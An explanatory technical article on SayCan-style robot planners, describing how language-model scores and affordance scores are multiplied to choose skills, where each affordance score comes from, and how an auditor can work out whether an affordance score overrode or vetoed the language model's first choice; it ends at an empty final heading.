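# How affordance scores overrule the language model in SayCan-style robot planners

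## What a SayCan-style planner computes and what it prints

SayCan is a method for planning a robot's actions one step at a time. At each step, it scores every action in the robot's repertoire by multiplying two numbers. A language model estimates how well the action fits the request, and a separate component estimates how likely the robot is to complete it in its present situation. SayCan selects the action with the highest product. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots introduced the method in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022).

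A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, contains plenty of household knowledge, but nothing in that text ties the knowledge to a particular robot or room. SayCan was designed to address this problem. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives the example of a user who types "I spilled my drink, can you help?" GPT-3 replies with a suggestion to try a vacuum cleaner, and FLAN replies with an apology for the spill. A robot without a vacuum cleaner can't act on either reply.

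The SayCan experiments use a mobile robot with a camera, an arm with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. It works in an office kitchen and a mock-up of that kitchen, among 15 everyday objects and five known places, such as the table and the trash can.

### Skills and the language score

A skill is a short behaviour the robot can carry out. Each skill has a text label, such as "pick up the sponge", and a control program that produces the movements. Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills, then planned with the ones that worked reliably and combined well, which were finding things, going to places, picking things up and putting them down. A SayCan planner can choose only from the listed skills. No label mentions a vacuum cleaner, so the planner cannot suggest one. It must also choose a label even when none suits the request, although one of the labels is "done", which tells the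 robot to stop.

SayCan uses a language model to score finished skill labels instead of having it write freely. A skill's language score is the probability the model gives the exact wording of its label as the next step of the plan. For "find a sponge", this is the probability of "find", times the probability of "a" after "find", times the probability of "sponge" after "find a", all given the prompt (the text that comes before the label).

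The code in *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, a personal copy of Google's open-source notebook for a simulated tabletop robot, attaches each of 53 labels to the prompt in turn. It asks GPT-3 for no new words. Instead, it adds up the log-probabilities of the label's tokens (the word fragments a model works with), which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities.

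Since the language score is the probability of a string, wording affects it. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling, or "a" where "an" belongs, could distort the scores, and that a prompt that mentioned apples many times skewed the scores for apples. Their prompt is a dialogue with 17 worked examples. In one, a person asks for an orange and the plan begins "find an orange". In another, a person asks for the peanuts and the plan begins "pick up the peanuts". Either opening could suit a request for a sponge, depending on where the sponge is, but the prompt doesn't include its location.

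### The value function

In the basic design, the second number comes from a value function, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to predict future reward. Ahn and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. If a skill succeeds with probability $p$ and later rewards aren't discounted, the expected reward is $1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$. So the value function predicts the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state.

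*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* gives the example of a robot facing a Red Bull can and an apple. The skills for picking up those two objects get high values, but no picking skill does when the robot is crossing an empty floor.

This prediction supplies the affordance score, usually a number between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a skill is to succeed in the current situation. ("Affordance" is the psychologist J. J. Gibson's word for what surroundings allow a creature to do.) Some SayCan skills get their affordance scores from hand-set rules instead, but the planner uses those scores in the same way. The value function is SayCan's critic, the engineering term for a learned model that scores another model's options. Its output doesn't depend on the request, so "pick up the apple" keeps its high value even when the user has asked for a sponge.

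### The selection loop

With both scores in hand, the procedure is short.

1. The planner writes the user's instruction into the prompt as a question, followed by the start of an answer: "I would: 1."
2. The language model scores every skill's label as the next words of that answer.
3. For each skill, the value function or rule takes the robot's current state and returns an affordance score.
4. The planner multiplies the two into a combined score and picks the skill with the highest one.
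5. The robot executes that skill, which changes the state. The planner appends the skill's label to the prompt and goes back to the scoring.

The loop stops when "done" wins. In the paper's notation, the combined score of a skill $\pi$ with label $\ell_\pi$ at step $n$ is

$$p(c_\pi \mid s_n, \ell_\pi) \; \times \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_{n-1}}, \ldots, \ell_{\pi_0})$$

where $c_\pi$ stands for the skill completing successfully, $s_n$ for the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $i$ for the instruction. The first factor is the affordance score and the second the language score. The state $s_n$ appears only in the first. The instruction and the record of earlier steps appear only in the second.

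The planner adds a skill's label to the prompt once the robot has tried the skill, whether or not the attempt worked. If the robot looks for a sponge and fails to reach it, the prompt still lists "find a sponge" as step one, and the language model scores the next step as though the sponge were at hand. Only the affordance scores can reflect the failure. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

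The notebook departs from the loop by detecting the objects on the table once, computing the affordance scores once, and picking all the steps before it moves the robot. The scores therefore stay the same for every step, even when earlier steps move the blocks.

### The assumption behind the product

Why multiply? The planner is after the probability that a skill moves the task forward. A skill either succeeds or fails, so that probability splits in two:

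$$p(\text{progress}) = p(\text{success})\,p(\text{progress} \mid \text{success}) + p(\text{failure})\,p(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure})$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that a successful skill advances the task with the probability given by the language score. This leaves the affordance score times the language score. They write the result with a proportionality sign, which is enough for ranking skills because doubling every language score would not change which skill ranks first.

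Neither assumption is quite true. A failed skill can leave things worse than before. A grasp that misses harmlessly and a grasp that knocks a full can onto the floor both count as zero, so two skills with equal chances of success get the same affordance score even if one does far more damage when it fails.

The language score ranks next steps decently, but it is a poor estimate of the quantity the derivation calls for, which is the probability that a skill advances the task if it succeeds. Suppose a user asks for a drink and a snack. Successfully fetching either the water or the apple first would advance the task, so both skills should have a probability near one. But the language model's probabilities for alternative continuations can't add up to more than one, so "find a water" and "find an apple" have to split that total.

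Multiplying the two scores is still in use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner named Text2Motion that scores each skill by multiplying a usefulness term from a language model by a probability of success. Unlike SayCan's language score, this usefulness term also depends on the states the robot passes through on the way to that step.

### The sponge

On the project website, Ahn and colleagues give an example in which the language model gives its highest score to "pick up the sponge". The robot cannot do that yet, so the affordance score for picking up is low and the planner chooses "find a sponge" instead. They describe this as the affordances' ability to "override" the language model. *Embodied Reasoning Through Planning with Language and Vision Foundation Models* (Xia, 2023) explains the method with a similar example. Asked how to put an apple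 on the table, the language model alone starts with "pick up the apple", but with the value functions included, the plan starts with "find an apple".

Invented numbers make the arithmetic visible:

| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| find a sponge | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| go to the table | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

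"Pick up the sponge" has by far the highest language score but the lowest combined score, below that of going to the table, which has little to do with the request.

An override is a step at which the skill with the highest combined score is not the one with the highest language score. A low affordance score for a skill that would not have been chosen anyway doesn't cause an override, nor does an affordance score that only widens the lead of the skill with the highest language score.

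An action with an affordance score of 0.05 can still be chosen if its language score is high enough relative to the others. If the language score for "pick up the sponge" rises to 0.95 and the one for "find a sponge" falls to 0.05, the planner chooses "pick up the sponge", by 0.0475 to 0.045. An action with an affordance score of exactly zero can't be chosen, because its product is zero whatever its language score. A veto is an override that happens because the action the language model scores highest has an affordance score of zero. A better prompt or a stronger language model may reverse an ordinary override, but it will never reverse a veto.

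Ahn and colleagues intend affordance scores to overrule SayCan's language model, because the model receives text but no camera image and so cannot tell whether the sponge is in front of the robot, across the room or already in the gripper. In an example from Everyday Robots, a user wants a snack, and "find a watermelon" may get a high language score even though there may be no watermelon nearby and the robot could not lift a large one. Some later planners choose skills with a model that also receives images. In *A Pragmatist Robot* (2025), a vision-language model selects each skill from the instruction and the current observation, which weakens the argument that the model should be overruled because it cannot see.

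### The words and the scores

The printed plan is the numbered list of steps that a person reads, without the scores used to choose them. On the website, Ahn and colleagues show a four-line plan for the request "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" The first line is "Find a sponge", and the other three have the robot pick it up, carry it to the user and stop.

The printed plan shows only the skill chosen at each step, not the skills it beat or by how much. The plan may be the language model's own idea of how to deal with a spill, but the first line would be the same if the language model had ranked "pick up the sponge" first and a low affordance score had pushed it down or a zero had ruled it out. For some steps, the website also charts the scores, with blue bars for language, red for affordance and green for the combination, so a reader can see when a skill scored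 high on language but low on affordance.

Google Research's online demo of PaLM-SayCan, the version built on the language model PaLM, lists the top five options for each step with one number apiece. For a spilled orange soda and a request for something to clean it up, the first step shows "find a sponge" at 1.00, "find an orange soda" at 0.14 and three others at 0.00. These look like combined scores, rescaled so that the top option always gets 1.00. "Pick up the sponge" is not among the five. Because the demo gives only one number per option, readers can't tell whether "pick up the sponge" had a high language score that a tiny affordance score cancelled, or a low language score to begin with.

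The demo also prints a one-sentence interpretation above the plan, roughly that the user wants the soda cleaned up and the robot will bring the sponge. The language model writes this sentence before the planner scores any skills, so the sentence cannot show an override either.

Before every movement, the notebook's code prints "GPT-3 says next step:" and then the step. The notebook also contains a second planner, without affordance scores, that prints the same line. The line is correct for that planner because GPT-3 writes the whole plan freely. In the SayCan planner, the printed step is the one with the highest combined score, so after an override the code labels as GPT-3's a step that GPT-3 did not rank first.

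## Where each affordance score comes from

The formula for the combined score is the same for every skill, but the affordance scores come from different sources. An auditor's first job is to list what produces each skill's score. On the kitchen robot, Ahn and colleagues use a trained neural network for picking things up, a distance for going places, and fixed numbers for putting things down and for stopping. A later version adds drawer skills, scored by a simple rule.

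| Kind of skill | Example label | Source of the affordance score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | "pick up the sponge" | Value function, then rescaling | 0 to 1 |
| Going and finding | "go to the table", "find a sponge" | Distance to a known location | 0 to 1 |
| Putting down | "put down the sponge" | Constant | 1.0 |
| Stopping | "done" | Constant | 0.1 |
| Using drawers | "open the drawer" | Whether the robot is next to the drawer | Possible or not |

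The appendix that lists the sources of the affordance scores has no entry for "bring it to you", the third step of the sponge plan. The user's position is one of the robot's five known locations, so the distance rule probably covers this step, but an auditor would have to confirm that in the code.

### Training the value function for picking

The value function for picking is built on a Q-function, a model that predicts future reward from the current state and one possible action. The state is mainly the camera image, and an action is a small movement of the arm, gripper or base. Because SayCan's rewards are 0 or 1, the output estimates the chance of a successful pick if the robot makes that movement next and then follows the skill's policy, the control program that chooses its movements.

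Training moves the Q-function's prediction at each moment toward its prediction for the following moment, or toward the actual reward once the attempt ends. Over many attempts, the final reward of 0 or 1 comes to affect earlier predictions, back to the moment when the arm starts to reach.

Ahn and colleagues did this training in simulation, using MT-Opt, a method for training one model on many robot tasks at once. They began with demonstrations in the simulator, which gave the model some successes to learn from, and then had the simulated robot practise. An image-translation network, RetinaGAN, made the simulated camera images look more realistic while preserving the objects' general structure. The training ran for about 100 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, with 3,000 CPU workers collecting attempts and another 3,000 computing training targets.

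One network computes the affordance scores for all the picking skills. It receives each skill's label as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so renaming a skill could change its affordance score as well as its language score.

The Q-function gives a number for each possible movement, but the planner needs a single number for the situation. It takes the highest:

$$v(s) = \max_a Q(s, a)$$

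The planner can't try every action, because positions and angles vary continuously. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random actions, scores them with the Q-function, keeps the best few, draws a new batch close to those, and repeats. Since the draws are random, two searches on the same image can return slightly different values. An auditor explaining a close decision needs the value the planner originally used, because a different skill might score highest if the value is recomputed.

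### Rescaling the raw values

The planner doesn't use $v(s)$ directly. Ahn and colleagues found that the raw values needed calibration, an adjustment that brings predicted chances closer to observed frequencies, before they could serve as probabilities. For picking, the values generally had a minimum when the skill was impossible and a maximum when it succeeded. They set these limits at 0.2 and 0.5 and stretched the range between them to run from 0 to 1:

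$$\text{affordance score} = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

"Clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. A raw value of 0.26 gives $0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2$, and a raw value of 0.41 gives $0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7$.

Rescaling can change which skill the planner chooses, because the planner multiplies scores and rescaling changes the ratios between them. A raw value of 0.41 is about 1.6 times as large as 0.26, but after rescaling the ratio is 3.5. The effect is stronger near the lower limit, where the nearly equal raw values 0.21 and 0.23 become 0.03 and 0.10.

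The lower limit also determines which picks are vetoed, because every raw value of 0.2 or less becomes exactly zero. Had the limit been 0.15, a raw value of 0.2 would have become 0.14, and the planner could still have chosen that pick if its language score was high enough. The planner treats all raw values of 0.5 or more as certain success, so it can't distinguish a fairly reliable pick from a nearly perfect one.

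Ahn and colleagues say that they determined the limits empirically and needed them because of "artifacts of training and each implementation", but they don't name any. One cause may be that they tuned their selection of training data to keep each skill's stored attempts close to half successes and half failures, which could pull the predictions away from the robot's real success rate. Another may be the difference between simulated and real kitchens. In either case, stretching the values between two limits doesn't guarantee that skills picked with a score of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time.

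### Distances, constants and drawers

For "go to" and "find" skills, the affordance score depends only on the distance $d$ to the target in metres. The formula in Ahn and colleagues is

$$\text{affordance score} = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{100 - d}{100 - 0},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The score falls by 0.01 per metre. A table five metres away gets 0.95, and one 20 metres away gets 0.80. If everything in a kitchen is within ten metres of the robot, all these skills score at least 0.9, so the rule barely distinguishes between them.

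When the planner selects "find a sponge", the robot goes to the sponge's stored coordinates without searching. Ahn and colleagues were mainly interested in planning, so they assumed that the locations of objects were known. The skill's score depends on the distance to the stored location, so a high score doesn't show that the robot has seen a sponge, and the score stays high if somebody has moved it.

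Putting an object down always scores 1.0. The robot lowers the object along a planned path until it touches a surface, then opens the gripper. Ahn and colleagues had also trained a skill for placing objects upright, but it only suited objects with a clear upright position, such as a water bottle. They justify the constant by saying that the language model already orders putting down after picking up. If the language model gets this order wrong, nothing else will stop the robot from trying to put down an apple it isn't holding.

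The SayCan paper's appendix gives two inconsistent descriptions of the affordance score for putting down an object. It first bases the score on the state of the gripper, then sets it to 1.0 a few paragraphs later. The two versions would differ whenever the gripper is empty, so an auditor needs to find out which one the robot runs.

The score for "done" is always 0.1. Ahn and colleagues chose a small positive number so that planning would end when no other skill was feasible. Strictly, that situation can't arise in their system, because the "put down" skill always scores 1.0. The constant reduces the score for "done" to a tenth of its language score at every step.

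In Ahn and colleagues' affordance scores, if the robot is next to the drawer, all drawer tasks count as possible, namely opening it, closing it, putting an object in and taking one out. The rule doesn't check whether the drawer is open, so putting an object into a closed drawer also counts as possible.

The drawer experiments show that such a score can be far from a skill's chance of success. The planner chose a correct sequence for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only 33% of them. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully, and it never completed "restock the coke and pepsi into the drawer". These rates cover whole requests, so individual drawer skills must have worked more often, but under the rule, every one of them counted as possible.

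### Skills that are already complete

The distance rule gives "go to the table" the maximum score when the robot is already at the table, because the distance is zero, even though going there is pointless. Picking has a similar problem, since the value function's output is highest when the skill has succeeded.

Ahn and colleagues add a rule that stops the planner from choosing a skill the robot has already completed. They describe it as a cap on the affordance scores. This could mean a ceiling that holds down the score of a completed skill, or a threshold above which the planner counts the skill as complete. They don't give a number for the cap.

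Builders who copy the rule have to decide what counts as complete. Ahn and colleagues give the example of driving to a table that the robot is already in front of, which suggests checking the robot's current situation. A rule that barred every skill already in the plan would cause problems for requests such as "How would you throw away two cokes?", one of their test instructions, because the robot has to find and pick up a can twice.

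With the completed-skill rule, a low affordance score for "pick up the sponge" can mean either that the sponge is out of reach or that it is already in the gripper. If the planner saves only the final score, an auditor can't tell these cases apart. Saving the raw value and whether the rule applied would solve this.

### Overrides without a learned critic

In the system that Ahn and colleagues tested, only picking has a learned critic, so not every override comes from a learned model. The abstract of *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* could easily suggest otherwise, because it describes value functions as the link between the language model and the physical world.

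An override involves at least two affordance scores, one for the skill that the language model ranks first and one for the skill that wins. In the sponge example, the low score for "pick up the sponge" comes from a neural network, and the high score for "find a sponge" is calculated from a distance. Other overrides involve no learned score. In one published run, a user asks for two sodas, and the low affordance score for "done" keeps the robot from stopping after it delivers the first. That score is a constant, 0.1.

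If the builder published the constants and the robot's distances along with the plan, a reader could calculate the affordance scores by hand and check an override of that kind without access to a neural network.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare because they don't share a meaning. A score of 0.9 is supposed to be a chance of success for a picking skill, but for "go to the table" it means that the table is ten metres away. The multiplication treats the two as equivalent. Ahn and colleagues present the mixture as a strength, since a builder can add any skill that comes with a score, and they wanted to show that SayCan works with different kinds of affordance function. But a comparison between a picking skill and a driving skill then depends partly on how someone chose the limits, which are 0.2 and 0.5 (unitless) for picking and 100 metres for driving.

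### One policy predicts, another moves the arm

Even for picking, the learned score describes a different policy from the one the robot uses. A Q-function predicts what will happen if a particular policy controls the robot. Ahn and colleagues take the score from a model trained by reinforcement learning, but they control the robot with a policy trained to imitate the actions in recorded demonstrations.

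| | Value function | Policy that moves the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| Training data | Attempts in simulation | 68,000 demonstrations by human operators, plus 12,000 successful autonomous attempts |
| Camera images | 640 × 512 pixels | 320 × 256 pixels |
| Gripper height as an input | Yes | No |

The robot moves using the imitation policies because they succeeded more often, but these policies output only movements, with no estimate of whether the movements will work. Their training data also left out attempts that human raters had marked as infeasible. The value function provides that estimate.

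The mismatch probably matters little when there is nothing to pick up. Neither policy can lift an apple from an empty floor, so a low value for one is good evidence that the other would fail too. The mismatch matters more when the object is in view. Suppose the reinforcement-learning policy is bad at grasping bags of chips and the imitation policy is good at it. The affordance score for the bag will then be too low, and the planner may pass over a skill that the robot could carry out. If the strengths are reversed, the planner may choose a pick that is likely to fail. Rescaling can correct for an average difference between the policies, but it can't correct for a difference that varies by object, because it applies the same two limits to every object.

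The size of the mismatch can also change. Ahn and colleagues ran 366 evaluations of their models on real robots, and moved a model into SayCan after it outperformed its predecessors. A new imitation policy changes the robot's actual chance of success, but the value function's output stays the same until someone retrains it. An auditor should therefore record the versions of both the policy and the value function.

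### Affordance scores from an answer key

Some of the paper's results rely on affordance scores from a text-only simulator rather than from a robot or critic. Ahn and colleagues built the simulator to tune the prompt quickly. Given a request and the correct sequence of skills, it generates affordance scores consistent with that sequence, along with scores for distracting alternatives. They then test whether SayCan recovers the correct sequence.

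In a test of 50 instructions, where success also required stopping at the right point, the planner succeeded 10% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt and 88% of the time with all 17. These results are useful evidence about the prompt, but not about the accuracy of the affordance scores, because the simulator derived those scores from the correct answer.

### The detector in the tabletop version

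Google's developers used an object detector called ViLD to supply the affordance scores in the open-source tabletop planner, which has no value function. The planner's robot moves blocks with a network that learned from a scripted program's demonstrations, and no critic was available for that network.

In the scoring code of *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, every skill except "done" picks up one named block and places it on a named target.

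1. The code takes the list of objects that the detector found and adds five fixed places, the middle of the table and its four corners.
2. For each skill, it checks whether the block is on the list. If so, it removes the block from a copy of the list, which normally prevents the planner from placing a block on itself.
3. It then checks whether the target is on the remaining list.
4. If both checks succeed, the affordance score is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
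5. "Done" always gets 0.2.

The notebook's default scene has four blocks and a red bowl. If the detector finds all five objects, 36 of the 52 block-moving skills score 1. The other 16 score 0 because they involve a bowl that isn't there or would put a block on itself. If the detector misses the red block, only 24 skills score 1, because the planner can't move that block or place anything on it.

These scores depend on whether the detector found the objects, even if the robot can't move them. A block that is hard to grasp gets the same 1 as an easy one. The notebook sets a minimum detection score of 0.4, but the detector's confidence makes no further difference once an object is on the list. The network that moves the arm produces a map of promising places to grasp, labeled "Picking affordances" in a code comment, but the planner doesn't use it in its scores.

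The notebook also lacks a completed-skill rule, so only the language score can discourage the planner from choosing the same step again.

The score for "done" is 0.2 in this notebook but 0.1 on the kitchen robot because such constants are specific to each implementation. Someone auditing a planner derived from this code should read the values in the program that runs. The notebook is a personal copy, and its owner may have changed it. The original is available for comparison in Google Research's public code repository.

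## Working out which score decided a step

An auditor who wants to know why the robot took a step needs the language and affordance scores for at least two skills: the one with the highest language score and the one the robot executed. The combined score alone isn't enough, because 0.06 could be 0.60 × 0.10 or 0.10 × 0.60.

With the scores saved, the procedure has six steps.

1. Read the code to find out how the planner combines the scores and which skills it scores at all.
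2. List the language score and the affordance score of every skill the planner scored at this step.
3. Mark the skill with the highest language score (A) and the skill with the highest combined score (B). If A and B are the same skill, there was no override.
4. If they differ and A's affordance score is zero, the step was a veto.
5. If they differ and A's affordance score is above zero, apply the ratio test below to see how close the decision was.
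6. Trace both affordance scores to their sources, which may be a neural network, a distance or a constant.

An auditor should read the code first because a description of the rule can mislead. *CAPE* (2022), which presents a way to correct robot plans when an action's preconditions aren't met, uses SayCan as a baseline and describes its score as the product of the log probability and the affordance. Taken literally, that rule would favour impossible skills. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by a small affordance score moves it toward zero. A skill with a language score of 0.60 and an affordance score of 0.1 would get about −0.05 and beat a skill with scores of 0.30 and 0.95, which would get about −1.14. The wording is probably loose and the program probably sensible, but an auditor has to check.

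The code also shows which skills the planner could have chosen. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), the planner faces thousands of possible actions at each step, too many to score one by one. The SayCan baseline there multiplies the scores only for a short list of the actions that the language model rates most likely. An action outside the short list can't be chosen, however feasible it is, and you can't tell from the saved scores that it was missing.

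### The ratio test

Write $L$ for a language score and $F$ for an affordance score. Skill B beats skill A when

$$L_B F_B > L_A F_A$$

If $L_B$ and $F_A$ are above zero, dividing both sides by them gives

$$\frac{F_B}{F_A} > \frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

B beats A exactly when the ratio of B's affordance score to A's is larger than the ratio of A's language score to B's. For example, if the language model scores A three times as high as B, then B needs an affordance score more than three times as high as A's.

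The same test works as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log F_B - \log F_A > \log L_A - \log L_B$$

This form is convenient because language-model software usually returns log-probabilities. It also turns the margin of the decision into a simple difference.

Only the ratios between scores matter, so normalised scores work as well as raw ones. The blue bars on the SayCan website show normalised language probabilities, and dividing every score by the same total doesn't change the ratios. An auditor can also explain why skill A lost to skill B without considering the other fifty-odd skills. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes this property for log-linear pooling, a family of rules that multiply probabilities. Removing some options doesn't change the ratios among the rest.

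### Three worked examples

The language scores in these examples are invented. The affordance scores follow the published rules and constants of the kitchen robot.

Suppose a user asks for a sponge. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.60 and "find a sponge" 0.30. The value function returns 0.23 for the pick, which is rescaled to an affordance score of 0.1. The sponge's stored location is five metres away, so "find a sponge" gets an affordance score of 0.95. The combined scores are 0.060 for picking and 0.285 for finding. The robot goes to find the sponge because finding's affordance score is 9.5 times that of picking, which outweighs picking's twofold advantage in language score.

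The two skills tie when the affordance score for picking is $0.285 / 0.60 = 0.475$. Undoing the rescaling gives a raw value of $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.475$, or about 0.34. If the value function had returned more than that, the robot would have reached for the sponge straight away, so the override was a mistake only if the correct value was above this threshold.

In the next example, the user has asked for two sodas and the robot has just delivered a coke. The language model gives "done" 0.80 and "find a pepsi" 0.10, so it scores stopping eight times as high as continuing. "Done" always has an affordance score of 0.1, and the pepsi is five metres away.

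$$0.80 \times 0.1 = 0.080 \qquad 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

The robot continues by a small margin. In natural logarithms, the affordance advantage is 2.25 and the language advantage is 2.08, a difference of 0.17, compared with 1.56 for the sponge. The robot would have stopped if the pepsi had been more than 20 metres away. It would also have stopped with the tabletop notebook's constants, which give "done" 0.2 and a feasible skill 1, because "done" would have scored 0.16 and the skill 0.10.

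The same constant probably decided the two-soda run that Ahn and colleagues published. They write in the caption that the affordance rating "overcomes potential early termination", but they don't give the scores. They also describe a nine-step plan that narrowly avoided stopping at step five, and a failed run in which the robot stopped too early. If the next useful skill in that failed run was to find something within ten metres, the language model must have scored "done" at least nine times as high as that skill.

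The last example is a veto. The user wants the sponge again, and the language model is almost certain about the next step, giving 0.98 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.01 to "find a sponge". The value function returns exactly 0.2 for picking, which rescaling turns into zero. Picking therefore gets a combined score of 0, and finding wins with 0.0095. If the value function had returned 0.21, just 0.01 higher, picking would have had an affordance score of 0.033 and won with a combined score of about 0.033, more than three times that of finding.

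The ratio test doesn't work for a veto, because it would divide by zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Some programmers avoid the error by adding a tiny number to every score. If that number is 0.000001, the veto becomes a penalty that a language advantage of about a million can overcome. Labels are several words long, so advantages of that size are possible when the rival makes little sense in context.

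### Which first choices can lose

The skill with the highest language score can't lose if its affordance score is 1, because no other skill has a higher language score and no affordance score exceeds 1. If its affordance score $F$ is lower, it is still certain to win when its language score is more than $1/F$ times that of every other skill.

| Language model's first choice | Affordance score | Language advantage that guarantees a win |
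|---|---|---|
| "put down the sponge" | 1.0 | Any |
| "find a sponge", ten metres away | 0.9 | About 1.1 times |
| "pick up the sponge", raw value 0.41 | 0.7 | About 1.4 times |
| "pick up the sponge", raw value 0.26 | 0.2 | 5 times |
| "done" | 0.1 | 10 times |
| "pick up the sponge", raw value 0.2 or less | 0 | None is enough |

On the kitchen robot, most overrides that matter will happen when the language model's first choice is to pick something up or to stop. When its first choice is to put something down, the language score alone decides the step, unless the completed-skill rule lowers the affordance score. In the tabletop notebook, every block-moving skill has an affordance score of 0 or 1, so an override happens only when the model's first choice scores 0, or when its first choice is "done" and another skill has a higher combined score.

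Readers can also use known constants to work backwards from published combined scores. In a run on Google Research's demo page, a user asks for a drink and a snack. After the robot delivers a water and puts it down, the demo lists "find an apple" at 1.00 and "done" at 0.00. If "done" had had the highest language score, its combined score would have been at least a tenth of the winner's, and the demo would have shown 0.10 or more. So, assuming the demo uses the paper's constant, the language model didn't rank "done" first. One possible reason is that the demo's interpretation sentence already names both the water bottle and the apple.

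### Why a single zero decides

Statisticians studied this kind of multiplication long before anyone used it to choose a robot's actions. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed methods for merging the numerical opinions of several experts. One method, the logarithmic opinion pool, takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the experts' probabilities, converts the results back, and rescales them to add up to one. For two experts, the pooled probability of an option $x$ is

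$$P(x) = c\, P_1(x)^{w_1} P_2(x)^{w_2}$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to one and $c$ does the rescaling. With both weights at one half, the pool is the square root of the product, times a constant. Neither the square root nor the constant changes which option ranks first, so SayCan picks the same skill as an equally weighted logarithmic pool of the two scores would.

If any expert with a weight above zero gives an option zero probability in such a pool, the pooled probability is also zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect". A linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves, has no veto effect. If SayCan averaged its scores, the last of the three examples would score 0.49 for picking and 0.48 for finding, and the robot would attempt a pick that the critic scored as impossible.

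Low scores above zero also count for more under multiplication than under averaging. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability, and reports that logarithmic pooling typically outperforms averaging on real-world forecasts. But those experts forecast the same event, while SayCan's language model and critic estimate different things, so that result can't justify multiplying their scores.

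In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue for geometric averaging (also called logarithmic pooling) when experts share the same information, and for plain multiplication when each expert has their own. SayCan resembles the second case, because only the language model receives the request and only the critic receives the robot's state. But Dietrich and List's experts, too, all give probabilities for the same events.

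Dietrich and List also exclude zeros from their definitions, since otherwise every option could get a zero from at least one expert, leaving nothing to choose. SayCan's constants prevent this. In the tabletop notebook, if the detector finds no blocks, every block-moving skill scores zero, so the planner picks "done", whose constant score is 0.2, and stops, even if the language model gave "done" the lowest score.

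In machine learning, this idea is called a product of experts. *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) multiplies the probabilities from several models so that each model can handle one constraint. One model may give a bad option a high probability as long as another gives it a very low one. Similarly, SayCan's value function doesn't need to account for the request, because the language score does.

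Hinton trains the models together, though, while SayCan combines separately trained components. Hinton notes that earlier research on such combinations had concentrated on finding the best weights. SayCan's formula has no weights to adjust, but the limits used in rescaling have a partly similar effect because they determine how far apart the affordance scores are.

### Equal exponents and unequal influence

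The score that varies more among the plausible skills has more influence on the choice, even though both scores enter the formula with an exponent of one.

Suppose the user asks for a soda and doesn't care which. The language model gives "find a coke" 0.100 and "find a pepsi" 0.098. The coke is eight metres away and the pepsi three, so their affordance scores are 0.92 and 0.97. The combined scores are 0.0920 and 0.0951, and the robot fetches the pepsi because it is nearer. When several skills have almost the same language score, even the small effect of distance on affordance scores can determine which one the robot chooses.

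This step counts as an override, but the language model's scores were nearly equal. An auditor who reports it should include both ratios, 1.02 for language and 1.05 for affordance. Otherwise, a reader might group it with the sponge example, where the ratios were 2 and 9.5.

The language score decides nearly everything when every plausible skill is a "find" skill for something nearby, because the affordance scores then all lie between 0.9 and 1. Language scores can also differ by factors of thousands, far more than the tenfold reduction for "done" can offset. Only an affordance score at or very close to zero reliably outweighs a large difference in language scores.

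Longer labels also tend to get lower language scores, because each extra word multiplies the score by a probability of at most one. Suppose the builder renames "find a pepsi" to "find a pepsi can" in the two-sodas example, and the language model gives "can" a probability of 0.8 after "pepsi". The language score falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and the combined score falls from 0.095 to 0.076. "Done" now has the highest combined score, 0.080, so the user gets only one soda.

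*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addresses this length bias by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes several candidate steps, each gets a letter, and the planner adds a last option for "not listed here". The model then chooses among the letters, so a step's length no longer directly affects its probability. This makes auditing harder because the candidates are now part of the prompt. Removing one could change the probabilities of the others, so a comparison of two options holds only for the list the model received.

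Different wordings of the same idea also compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is on the list of answers, any probability the model gives to "PC" is lost. In SayCan, "grab the sponge" would take probability away from "pick up the sponge" in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues propose reweighting each option by how likely it is to begin with in that kind of task. Doing this would change a planner's language ratios and might change its overrides.

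According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition can't change a model's answer if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. An auditor can adapt this to overrides by giving all the missing probability to the skill that lost and multiplying by its affordance score again. In the sponge example, the two labels add up to 0.90, so at most 0.10 is missing. Picking's combined score would rise to $0.70 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, still far below 0.285. In the two-sodas example, the combined score for "done" would rise to 0.090, just short of 0.095, so neither override would be reversed. This check needs the raw language scores, because normalising them hides how much probability is missing.

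### How an override carries forward

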